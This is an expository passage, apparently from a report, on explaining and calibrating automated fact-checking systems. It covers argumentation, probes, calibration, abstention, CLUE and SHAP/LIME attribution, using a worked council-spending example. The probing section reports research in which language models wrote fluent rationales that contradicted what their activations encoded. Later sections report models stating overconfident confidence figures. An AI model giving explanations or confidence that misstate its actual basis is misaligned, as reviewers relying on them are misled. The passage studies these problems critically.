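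Later systems obtain arguments or estimate their strengths differently. ArgRAG takes its arguments from retrieved sources, according to *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), whereas Freedman and colleagues' come from the model's memory. *ART* (2026) estimates strengths by comparing arguments in pairs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that argumentation naturally produces a debate structure rather than a label. This structure could suit fact-checkers who publish the evidence on an unverifiable claim without a verdict.

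Accuracy depends partly on a claim's starting value. When GPT-4o judged medical claims from a neutral start of 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, it was right 74% of the time with two arguments and 76% with six. Asking it directly for a verdict gave 85%. Accuracy rose to between 80% and 83% when the claim started from the model's own confidence in it, but no argument explains that number. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, found the same pattern when predicting the outcomes of debates and discussions, where their method did almost four points worse from a neutral start.

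### What readable models cost

The case for accepting some loss goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. Freedman and colleagues quote her line that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A simplified explanation of a black-box model must disagree with the model on some items, because otherwise it could replace the model. The reviewer can't tell whether the item in front of them is one of these.

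A common objection is that simple models are less accurate on complex tasks, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) maintains, though the gap is sometimes small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that its best transparent model and an opaque one differed in accuracy by less than 5% on average. Readable rules may also leave some cases undecided. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor kidney allocation, such rules decided 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of decisions was 9.1% higher than with a black-box model.

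Those kidney results may not carry over to news. A kidney record consists largely of measurements with agreed meanings, but an article has to be turned into features, now usually by a language model, before a readable rule can apply. For text, the practical choice is therefore often which step of the scoring to leave opaque.

Han and colleagues measured how much fact-checking performance is lost when a formula decides the verdict. They gave the same language model ten retrieved passages per claim and compared its direct verdicts with those of ArgRAG, which uses such a formula.

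| Who or what gives the verdict | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, from the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Formula (ArgRAG) | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Language model, with advice from a formal step where passages conflict | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG gives every passage the same initial strength, which probably accounts for part of the loss. Letting a model estimate the strengths, and the weight of each link between passages, recovered 6.5 points on AVeriTeC but only 0.5 on CONFACT.

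The method in the last row is Han and colleagues' own. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one defeats the other, and the language model receives all the passages along with a list of the undefeated ones. In one case, a headline said that a hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, while the body of the same report attributed the injury to vomiting. The body text had the higher credibility score, and the model reached the right answer. But the model doesn't have to follow the list, and a reviewer again can't see how it reached its verdict. For most claims (73% to 94%, depending on the dataset), no passage was defeated, so the list gave the model no guidance.

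Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model used its evidence. On CONFACT, the language model was 78.6% accurate with no passages, slightly better than with ten.

Losing three or four points might be acceptable if readable parts help reviewers catch the remaining errors, but losing sixteen would be hard to justify. None of these comparisons tested whether readable parts help, because none involved reviewers. Freedman and colleagues and Shupta and colleagues both leave studies with people to future work.

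### Reading the model's internal states

Some researchers keep the opaque model and look inside it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts some property from these numbers. To probe the council verifier, a researcher would collect claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it supports, record the verifier's activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new claims, the activations contain information about whether the evidence supports a claim, though the verifier may not use it.

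Activations are hard to read directly because one number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect better probes.

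*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that links such features to a classifier's predictions. One example is a feature that responds to sports statistics in a model that sorts news by topic. The user can see example passages, type in new text to test the feature, and check which errors the classifier makes when the feature is active. In a credibility scorer, the same view might reveal a feature for local-government vocabulary that is associated with low scores regardless of the evidence. The name given to a feature is still an interpretation of the examples.

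Results on classification are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the apparent advantage of sparse features shrank against a stronger probe on the raw activations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that more favourable results need not contradict this, because the studies differ in their baselines, their choice of features and how they combine activations across a text. Accuracy is also not all that matters to a reviewer, who could read through twenty features but not thousands. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a suitable test, classifying texts from 1, 20 or 100 features.

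Ananthula and Kumarappan show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model's written explanation is reliable. They trained small language models to write a rationale followed by a short structured claim. An extra training objective made the activations over the rationale predict the correct claim. In one experiment, the input was computer code, and the claims were about properties such as how long the program takes to run. A classifier could identify the correct claims from the activations 98.6% of the time.

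The model's written explanations were fluent but wrong. For a program that sorts a list, its structured claims were correct, but its prose described adding up the numbers in a list. In a follow-up run, the prose stated the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Making the extra objective 10,000 times stronger changed nothing, because the objective acts on the activations and does not directly affect the choice of words.

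Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that did not match the code, which accounts for some of the mismatch, and the models were tiny by current standards. The 18% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a working fact-checking system writes unfaithful rationales. The experiment does establish that a model's explanation can differ from what its activations encode. For example, a probe might find in the council verifier's activations that the accounts contradict the claim, while the rationale on the reviewer's screen is about the last election.

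## Saying what the number means and why the system is unsure

The Polish director asked Warren and colleagues what separates 65 from 74 confidence. If the tool is calibrated, verdicts it gives with 65% confidence will include about nine more errors per hundred than verdicts it gives with 74%. A reviewer can't see this difference on a single claim, but an operator choosing a threshold will see it over a month of claims.

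A credibility score is the probability that the claim is true, while confidence is the probability that the verdict is right. The council claim has a score of 0.20, so a system that has to choose between true and false labels it false with a confidence of 0.80. If the screen shows only "20%", a reviewer could easily think the system is unsure.

### Testing calibration

To test calibration, an operator takes claims that people have already judged true or false, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of claims that proved true. Suppose one bin holds 200 claims with a mean score of 0.75, and 120 of them (60%) proved true. The gap is 15 points, so a reviewer who sees a score of 0.75 from this system should read it as a 60% chance that the claim is true.

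Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in bin − mean score in bin|

If the test has 1,000 claims, this bin adds 200/1,000 × 15, or 3 points, to the total. Many researchers use the same formula to compare confidence with the share of verdicts that were right.

The share of true claims in a bin is unreliable when the bin is small. In a bin of 200 claims, chance could plausibly move that share by about 7 points either way, so a 15-point gap is probably real. In a bin of 20 claims, of which 12 prove true, chance could move it by about 21 points.

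ECE has other weaknesses. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins and can make an uninformative predictor look good. For example, if 40% of test claims are true, a program that scores every claim 0.40 has an ECE of zero, even though its scores cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin, as when scores are too high for health claims and too low for claims about local politics.

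AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. For the council claim, which scored 0.20, the squared difference is 0.04 if the claim is false and 0.64 if it is true.

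### Recalibration

The usual way to correct badly calibrated scores is temperature scaling. The operator divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of labelled claims. A temperature above 1 pulls all the scores towards 0.50. Turning 0.75 into 0.60 takes a temperature of about 2.7, which would also turn the council claim's 0.20 into 0.37. The claim would then lose its flag, because 0.37 is above the operator's threshold of 0.30. But the order of the claims stays the same, so moving the threshold to 0.42 would restore the same flags.

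This works as long as new claims resemble the ones used to choose the temperature. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling corrected overconfident neural networks on familiar data, but Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that such corrections fell short once the data changed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images left the calibration error on cloudy ones unchanged at 0.40. A verifier calibrated on last year's political claims could have the same problem with claims about a new disease.

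Some models put nearly all their probability on one answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tests answers to scientific questions, argues that temperature scaling can't help these models because the small differences that remain are mostly noise.

Changing the language causes a similar problem. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Like a verifier, these models return a probability for each of several options. The tasks included judging whether one text implies another and whether a text is toxic, but not fact-checking. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled.

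Recalibrating each language separately with 500 labelled items per language reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, while reusing the English temperature overcorrected and left the models underconfident. A small fact-checking organisation may not have 500 settled claims in one language. With a separate threshold for Tamil, restoring 95% accuracy meant accepting only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English. The remaining 40% of the Tamil answers would go to a reviewer.

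Using a language model to translate an English test set can hide a fall in accuracy when the translations are used as labelled claims. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items that people had translated, but by only 0.6 points on items that a language model had translated. The two groups covered different tasks, which explains some of the difference. But when Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same items, the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons.

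### A flag is not a probability of falsehood

Calibration also depends on how common false claims are, and they are usually much rarer on a platform than in a test set. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 posts are false, and the system flags 90% of the false posts and 5% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 false posts and 490 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct, but a reviewer told that the system "catches 90% of false posts" might expect 90% of the flags to be correct.

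The same system does far better on collections with more false items:

| False items among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 91% | 8,190 | 45 | 99% |

The 91% comes from real fact-checks. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) collected 137,393 claims that fact-checkers had clearly rated true or false, and 125,215 of them were rated false. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so a verifier trained on their archives gets hardly any examples of the ordinary true statements that fill a platform.

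An operator who knows both proportions can correct the score. A score of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4 that the claim is true. If the system was calibrated on a test set in which half the claims were true, but 98% of live posts are true, the operator multiplies those odds by 49 and gets about 12 to 1, or a score of 0.92. This assumes that true items look the same in the test set as in live posts, and that false items do too, which may not hold. The council claim probably needs a smaller correction, because a claim detector selected it and false claims may be more common among the claims it selects than among posts in general.

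To find out how common false posts are, the operator has to check a random sample that includes unflagged posts. Checking only flagged posts would miss the 20 false posts that the system did not flag.

A flag that is right 27% of the time can still be useful, since a flagged post is 13 times as likely to be false as an average one. The flag is better used to choose posts for review than to remove them. A line beside it, such as "reviewers found 180 of the last 670 flagged posts false", would show fact-checkers how often flags are right.

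### Asking a language model how sure it is

Many systems get their confidence figure by prompting a language model for one. Researchers call this verbalised confidence. The model generates the figure the same way as the rest of its answer, and the figure may not match the probabilities the model calculates for its verdict.

On difficult claims, these figures can be much too high. Wang, Khalid and colleagues asked models to judge claims from three fact-checking datasets without looking anything up (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026). The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence was about 24 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro on scientific claims and 39 points for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several facts.

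Wang and colleagues reduced these errors to 13 and 21 points by replacing the stated figure with two measurements. The first is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the verdicts "true" and "false". For the second, the model writes one set of reasons assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false, and a different model checks whether the two sets contradict each other. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Australia will name Canberra in both sets. The errors are still too large for a reviewer to read the result as a percentage.

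Newer models have done better on easier claims. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in four set-ups and found an ECE of 1 to 5 points. But the test used only 95 claims, and accuracy was 92% to 98%. A model that is nearly always right can look calibrated by stating 97% confidence every time, so this result doesn't predict how well calibrated GPT-5.4 would be on a disputed claim like the council's.

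Evidence from outside fact-checking suggests that better models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Some models are also underconfident while others are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to guess who wrote a text. Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. A reviewer who has learned what "80% sure" means in one tool may have to learn it again after the operator changes the model.

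Confidence is even harder to rely on in specialist subjects. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) asked five large models medical questions and used AUROC to measure how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On specialist questions, the values ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, close to guessing for most of the models. Three of the five scored above 0.8 on one set of standard questions. Those high values are uncertain because each set had only 200 questions and the models made very few errors on the easiest set.

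Confident wording has similar problems. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's English answers worded as near-certain were wrong, as were 18% of those in Mandarin.

Training may partly explain why models overstate their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuning that makes models follow instructions also pushes their stated confidence towards certainty. The paper's method adjusts the stated figure to match an estimate of accuracy read from inside the model, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) avoids stated figures by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a claim's wording under a "factual" and a "non-factual" condition, so that errors common to both cancel out. An operator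 who can't look inside the model should test the stated figure on local claims and recalibrate it before showing it to anyone.

### Four causes of doubt

A reviewer can't decide what to do next from a probability alone, even a well-calibrated one, because that decision depends on why the system is unsure. At least four causes of uncertainty matter in fact-checking.

| Cause | Council example | Does the verifier's probability capture it? | What the reviewer can do |
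|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The accounts contradict the claim and the news report supports it | Often, by dividing the probability between "supported" and "refuted" | Find out what each source counted |
| Missing evidence | The search found no register of contracts | Partly, if "not enough information" is an option and the gap is visible in the documents | Look for the document or ask the council |
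| Doubtful sources | The report gives no figures | Only if the system rates sources and uses the ratings | Judge the source |
| Unfamiliar input | The training data had few claims about council finances | Unreliably, since confidence can stay high while accuracy falls | Give the score less weight |

Missing evidence and unfamiliar input are easy to confuse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* separates them by whether the input still contains the answer. In the council case, the input is unfamiliar if the search finds the accounts but the verifier has never seen a council's accounts before. The evidence is missing if the search doesn't find the accounts, and more training won't fix that.

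A single credibility score can hide a lack of evidence. Suppose the verifier gives the council claim probabilities of 0.17 for "supported", 0.68 for "refuted" and 0.15 for "not enough information". The system leaves out the last figure and calculates the score as 0.17/(0.17 + 0.68), or 0.20. A second claim with probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80 would also score 0.20, even though the verifier found very little evidence either way. Both claims get the same flag unless the system shows the third figure or withholds the score when that figure is high.

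### When the system should give no verdict

A system abstains when it withholds a verdict. Abstaining differs from giving the verdict "not enough information", which is a judgement about the evidence and can be wrong, for example if the verifier overlooked a passage that settles the claim. A system can abstain for any reason, including that nobody has tested it in the claim's language.

For a system that abstains, coverage is the share of claims it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Neither figure means much alone, since a system could reach 100% selective accuracy by answering only one easy claim.

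Yang's fact-checking system answered 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage) and got 87 of those right (97.8% selective accuracy). The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 93 right. Each made two errors, so abstaining left six claims for a person to check without reducing the number of errors. The model decided when to answer "uncertain" without using a formula or threshold. Five of the six abstentions relied on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the answers.

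Larger differences appeared when Qazi and colleagues gave nine older models 5,000 claims in 47 languages. They counted any hedged answer, even "probably", as no verdict. Up to 89% of GPT-4o's definite answers were right, but at its most cautious it gave definite answers for fewer than 40% of claims. The much smaller Llama-2 7B answered up to 88% of claims and was right about 60% of the time. Per 100 claims, that is roughly 4 wrong verdicts for GPT-4o and 35 for Llama. Instructing the models to act as professional fact-checkers made the small ones give verdicts more often, including on claims where no verdict would have been safer. Small organisations are more likely to use cheap models, so they may get more verdicts and more errors.

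When the system abstains, it should still explain why. A message such as "No verdict: the search found no accounts for last year" is more useful than "uncertain" because the reviewer then knows to look for those accounts.

### Putting a conflict into words

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a three-step method that explains a verifier's uncertainty when pieces of evidence agree or conflict.

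CLUE first measures how unsure a language model is about a claim. The model reads the claim with two pieces of evidence and gives probabilities to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". CLUE then calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one verdict has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three are equal. For the council claim's probabilities of 0.17, 0.68 and 0.15, the entropy is 0.85, so the model is fairly unsure. The entropy doesn't show why the model is unsure, because it would be the same if the three verdicts swapped probabilities.

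Second, CLUE looks for passages that agree or conflict. It compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the two pieces with each other. For each pair it uses the attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on one word when processing another. It takes them from the part of the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict. An algorithm groups words that are strongly linked by these weights, which gives pairs of short passages. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and CLUE keeps the three pairs with the highest weights. In the council case these might be:

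- "doubled its spending" in the claim and "from 2.0 to 2.6 million" in the accounts, which disagree
- "doubled its spending" in the claim and "doubled" in the news report, which agree
- "from 2.0 to 2.6 million" in the accounts and "doubled" in the news report, which disagree

Third, the model receives the three pairs, writes its verdict, and then explains how the pairs affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention as it writes, by multiplying the weight on every word outside the chosen passages by 0.01 in 100 selected parts of the model. Sun and colleagues selected those parts by switching off one part at a time and measuring how much the entropy changed.

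CLUE was tested on three open models with between 9 and 14 billion parameters, using 600 claims from each of two datasets. HealthVer contains health claims, and DRUID is closer to everyday fact-checking. For comparison, the same models wrote explanations after finding the conflicts themselves.

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, recorded how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention a word that changes the entropy than one that doesn't. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between entropy change and mention was negative for the comparison method (−0.03 to −0.13) and positive with steering (0.02 to 0.10).

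CLUE therefore did better than the comparison, but a correlation of 0.10 is very weak and accounts for about 1% of the variation. Four of the six steered results were statistically significant, but the test may overstate their significance because it treats 7,200 altered inputs as independent, although each claim supplied twelve of them. The published prompt also leaves out the entropy, so the model has to explain a level of uncertainty that isn't in its input.

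The human ratings give only limited support for CLUE. Twelve native English speakers, recruited online, ranked three explanations for each claim, two from versions of CLUE and one from the comparison method. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would put one of the two CLUE explanations first about 67% of the time. Agreement between raters was also very low, below 0.1 in 16 of 20 comparisons on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The ratings don't measure how the explanations affect fact-checkers' decisions, which needs a different kind of study.

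The passages can be poor too. When Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs, 35 contained an incomplete or vague passage, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those mistakes reached the explanations. CLUE needs access to the model's internal weights, so it can't explain uncertainty in a closed commercial model. It also covers only uncertainty that comes from conflict or agreement in the evidence. If a verifier is unsure because it has rarely seen council accounts, CLUE will still prompt it to attribute its uncertainty to the three pairs.

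For the council claim, a good explanation from such a method would read:

> The claim is probably false, but two sources conflict. The figures in the council's accounts (page 31) contradict "doubled", while the news report (paragraph 4) supports it without giving figures. The two may be based on different counts, so it would help to ask the reporter whether the report includes agency staff.

CLUE could in principle identify the disagreement and the passages it comes from. The advice about agency staff would have to come from a system that also tracks what the search did not find. The operator could check whether the disagreement caused the uncertainty by removing the news report, running the verifier again and seeing whether the entropy falls.

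## Tracing a score to evidence and words

Removing a document and running the verifier again also shows how that document affected the score. Suppose the operator tries every combination of the accounts (A) and the news report (B) with the council claim. Adding the article about the election (C) to any of these combinations doesn't change the score.

| Documents the verifier reads | Credibility score |
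|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.20 |

In the table, adding A first lowers the score by 0.40, but adding it after B lowers it by 0.50, so A's share of the score isn't obvious. Attribution methods combine such effects into one number per document or word. They differ in how they combine them and in how much access to the model they need.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. When it is applied to a score, each document's share is its average effect on the score over every order in which the documents could arrive. Document A lowers the score by 0.40 if it comes before B and by 0.50 if it comes after, so its share is −0.45. B raises the score by 0.20 if it comes before A and by 0.10 if it comes after, so its share is +0.15. C's share is 0. The shares add up to −0.30, the difference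 between the final score of 0.20 and the starting score of 0.50.

For n documents, the share of document i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every group S of documents that leaves out i, where |S| is the number of documents in S and f(S) is the verifier's score when given those documents. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the documents in which exactly those in S come before i.

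Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used method SHAP on Shapley values. They showed that these are the only additive shares that satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

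The number of combinations doubles with each added document. Three documents require eight runs of the verifier, but twenty would require more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates each document's share of the score from a sample of combinations. SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a closed commercial model if the operator can pay for the calls.

SHAP is harder to apply to words because most models can't skip one. The method has to replace the omitted word with something, such as a blank marker or typical values from other texts. Using values from other texts usually assumes that features are independent, but words rarely are. For example, combining "from 2.0" with a random second figure could produce accounts that no council would publish.

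### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one item. It deletes random words or documents, records the model's score for each altered version, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

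Here f(z) is the real model's score for altered version z, D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complicated formulas. For text, it limits the number of words in the explanation. Like SHAP, LIME needs only the model's outputs.

If each deleted document halves the weight, LIME fits this formula to the council claim:

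g = 0.544 − 0.467a + 0.133b

Each of a and b is 1 when its document is present and 0 when it is absent. The shares are close to the Shapley values, but with both documents the formula gives 0.21 instead of 0.20. The shares also depend on σ. A very large σ gives −0.45 and +0.15, while a very small σ gives nearly −0.50 and +0.10. This second pair matches the effects of removing one document at a time from the full set.

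Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when given suitable weights. A version that keeps k of M features gets the weight (M − 1) ÷ [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)]. The weight is infinite for the empty and full versions, so the formula must match the scores of both exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A credibility scorer could likewise learn to rely on an outlet's standard footer, and its accuracy on similar articles wouldn't reveal the problem.

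A straight-line formula can't describe every model, even close to a single item. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions of the item and showing the user the result.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input and moves in a straight line to the real one, averaging the gradient along the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general formula, which for a single blank input x′ becomes:

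IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real input x. In a text model, the inputs are lists of numbers that represent words. Calculating gradients for them requires access to the model's internals, so this method can't explain a model that the operator reaches only through a commercial service.

If the verifier could read each document at any strength from 0 to 1, its score for the council claim could be 0.50 − 0.40a + 0.20b − 0.10ab, where a and b are the strengths of documents A and B. This formula reproduces all four scores in the first table. As both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for A moves from −0.40 to −0.50 and averages −0.45, while the gradient for B averages +0.15. These averages match the Shapley values, but a different formula that reproduced the same four scores could give different shares.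 Text also has no natural halfway point between a word and a blank.

| Method | What the operator needs | A choice that changes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Scores for many altered inputs | What fills the place of a missing feature |
| LIME | Scores for many altered inputs | How quickly weight falls with distance |
| Integrated gradients | The model's gradients | The blank input |

### A verifier that barely uses its evidence

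A second verifier also gives the council claim 0.20, but it gives 0.22 with no documents, 0.21 with only document A, and 0.22 with only document B.

| | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no documents | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Share of A | −0.45 | −0.015 |
| Share of B | +0.15 | −0.005 |
| Share of C | 0 | 0 |
| Final score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second verifier barely uses its evidence, and may simply have learned to distrust claims of this type.

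The reviewer needs to see the starting score and each document's share, because the difference between the starting and final scores is not enough to diagnose the problem. If A had a share of −0.30 and B had +0.28, the total would also be −0.02, even though the verifier was using both documents.

### Attributions for real verifiers

In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) tested five existing verifiers for this kind of behaviour. RoBERTa and GFCE are small language models that they trained for the task, and GFCE learns to label useful evidence and give verdicts at the same time. The other three, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are general-purpose models that they prompted.

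Bussotti and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP by treating each sentence or table cell as a separate piece of evidence and keeping the claim unchanged. They used 500 altered versions of the evidence per explanation for RoBERTa and GFCE, and 100 for Llama because it takes a lot of computation to run. They did not apply either method to the two commercial models, which would have needed hundreds of calls for each claim.

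The claims came from four datasets, one of them in two versions. Bussotti and colleagues imitated a real search by mixing irrelevant evidence with evidence people had marked as relevant.

| Dataset | Claims | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS, with and without a "not enough information" label | Complex claims about Wikipedia text and tables | Results of an actual search, which found 36% of the relevant evidence; only 7% of its results were relevant |
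| SciFact | Scientific claims written by experts | Up to 20 sentences from other abstracts |
| FM2 | Claims that players of an online game wrote to fool one another | Wikipedia sentences that the player had not used |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims checked against the web | An average of 5.5 question-and-answer pairs with little relevance |

The researchers then tested whether the attributions could separate useful evidence from noise. They counted a piece of evidence as useful if the absolute values of its shares added up to more than a threshold. For each combination of dataset, verifier and method, they chose the threshold that worked best on 100 labelled training claims and used it in the test. The results therefore depend on the threshold as well as the attributions.

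SHAP beat LIME on accuracy in 8 of 13 comparisons (62%), on F1 for useful evidence in 9 (69%) and on F1 for noise in 7 (54%). With so few comparisons, SHAP's lead could easily be chance.

The post-hoc methods did better against GFCE's built-in explainer, beating it in 13 of 15 comparisons (three measures on five versions of the datasets). Bussotti and colleagues conclude that GFCE's verifier contains information about relevance that its explainer does not capture. The thresholds may also have helped the post-hoc methods, because the researchers had tuned them to the same F1 measures, while the built-in explainer gives yes-or-no labels directly.

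Noise was easier to recognise than useful evidence. A simple program that only compared the wording of the claim and the evidence was often about as accurate overall as the other methods, because most of the evidence was noise, but it was much worse at finding useful evidence on four of the five dataset versions. The prompted models' lists of useful evidence, particularly Claude's, often matched the human labels well, but they don't establish what the models based their verdicts on.

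These scores measure agreement with people's labels, so a faithful attribution can score badly if the verifier relied on an irrelevant sentence. A verifier can also score well while hardly using its evidence, because a threshold can separate useful evidence from noise even when both contribute very little. In GFCE, the most influential piece of evidence contributed no more than about 0.2 on average to "supported" and "refuted" verdicts.

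### The claim/baseline component

Bussotti and colleagues also measured what remained of each prediction after subtracting the shares of the evidence. They call this remainder the claim/baseline component. In the council example, it is the score with no documents, which is 0.50 for the first verifier and 0.22 for the second.

On AVeriTeC, the dataset closest to a fact-checker's ordinary work, this component dominated RoBERTa's verdicts, and GFCE behaved similarly. On the version of FEVEROUS without the "not enough information" label, however, useful evidence accounted for most of RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts, while only the claim/baseline component was clearly different from zero for its "supported" verdicts. The model may have been calling claims true unless it found evidence against them, in which case a failed search would make a false claim look credible.

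Llama appeared to rely more on the evidence and to draw on more of it. Bussotti and colleagues treat this as a rough pattern because they were limited to 100 altered versions per explanation. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost more than 20 points on some measures, so an organisation that can't run the large model can't assume the smaller one will behave the same way.

The attributions also showed that, on AVeriTeC, a single piece of evidence could push RoBERTa or GFCE towards "not enough information", although adding evidence shouldn't make the evidence less sufficient. Bussotti and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too few claims with that label to learn it properly.

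They warn against reading the claim/baseline component as the causal effect of the claim. It can reflect the claim's wording, but also the model's default verdict and other tendencies unrelated to that claim. The second council verifier might give 0.22 because the wording looks suspicious, or because it gives about 0.22 to anything without evidence. The operator could test this by scoring a variety of claims without documents and checking whether the scores differ.

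The study is less informative about claims like the council's, where sources conflict. Bussotti and colleagues excluded AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence" label, which covered 6.5% of the claims, because none of the verifiers could predict it. Computing time is less of an obstacle. One explanation took a few seconds for RoBERTa and tens of seconds for larger verifiers. For a claim with only three documents, the operator can calculate the exact shares from eight runs.

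### Erasure tests

An erasure test removes whatever an explanation identifies as important and measures how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of this kind:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the explanation)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(explanation alone)

In both measures, p is the probability the model assigns to the verdict it gave on the full input. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons ought to weaken the verdict. Sufficiency should be low, because the real reasons alone should be enough to support it.

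The first council verifier gives "false" a probability of 0.80. If the explanation names A, comprehensiveness is 0.50, because the probability falls to 0.30 without A. Sufficiency is −0.10, because the probability is 0.90 with A alone. It is negative because B lowers the probability of "false", so the verifier is more confident with A alone than with all the evidence. An explanation that named B would fail both tests, with a comprehensiveness of −0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.50.

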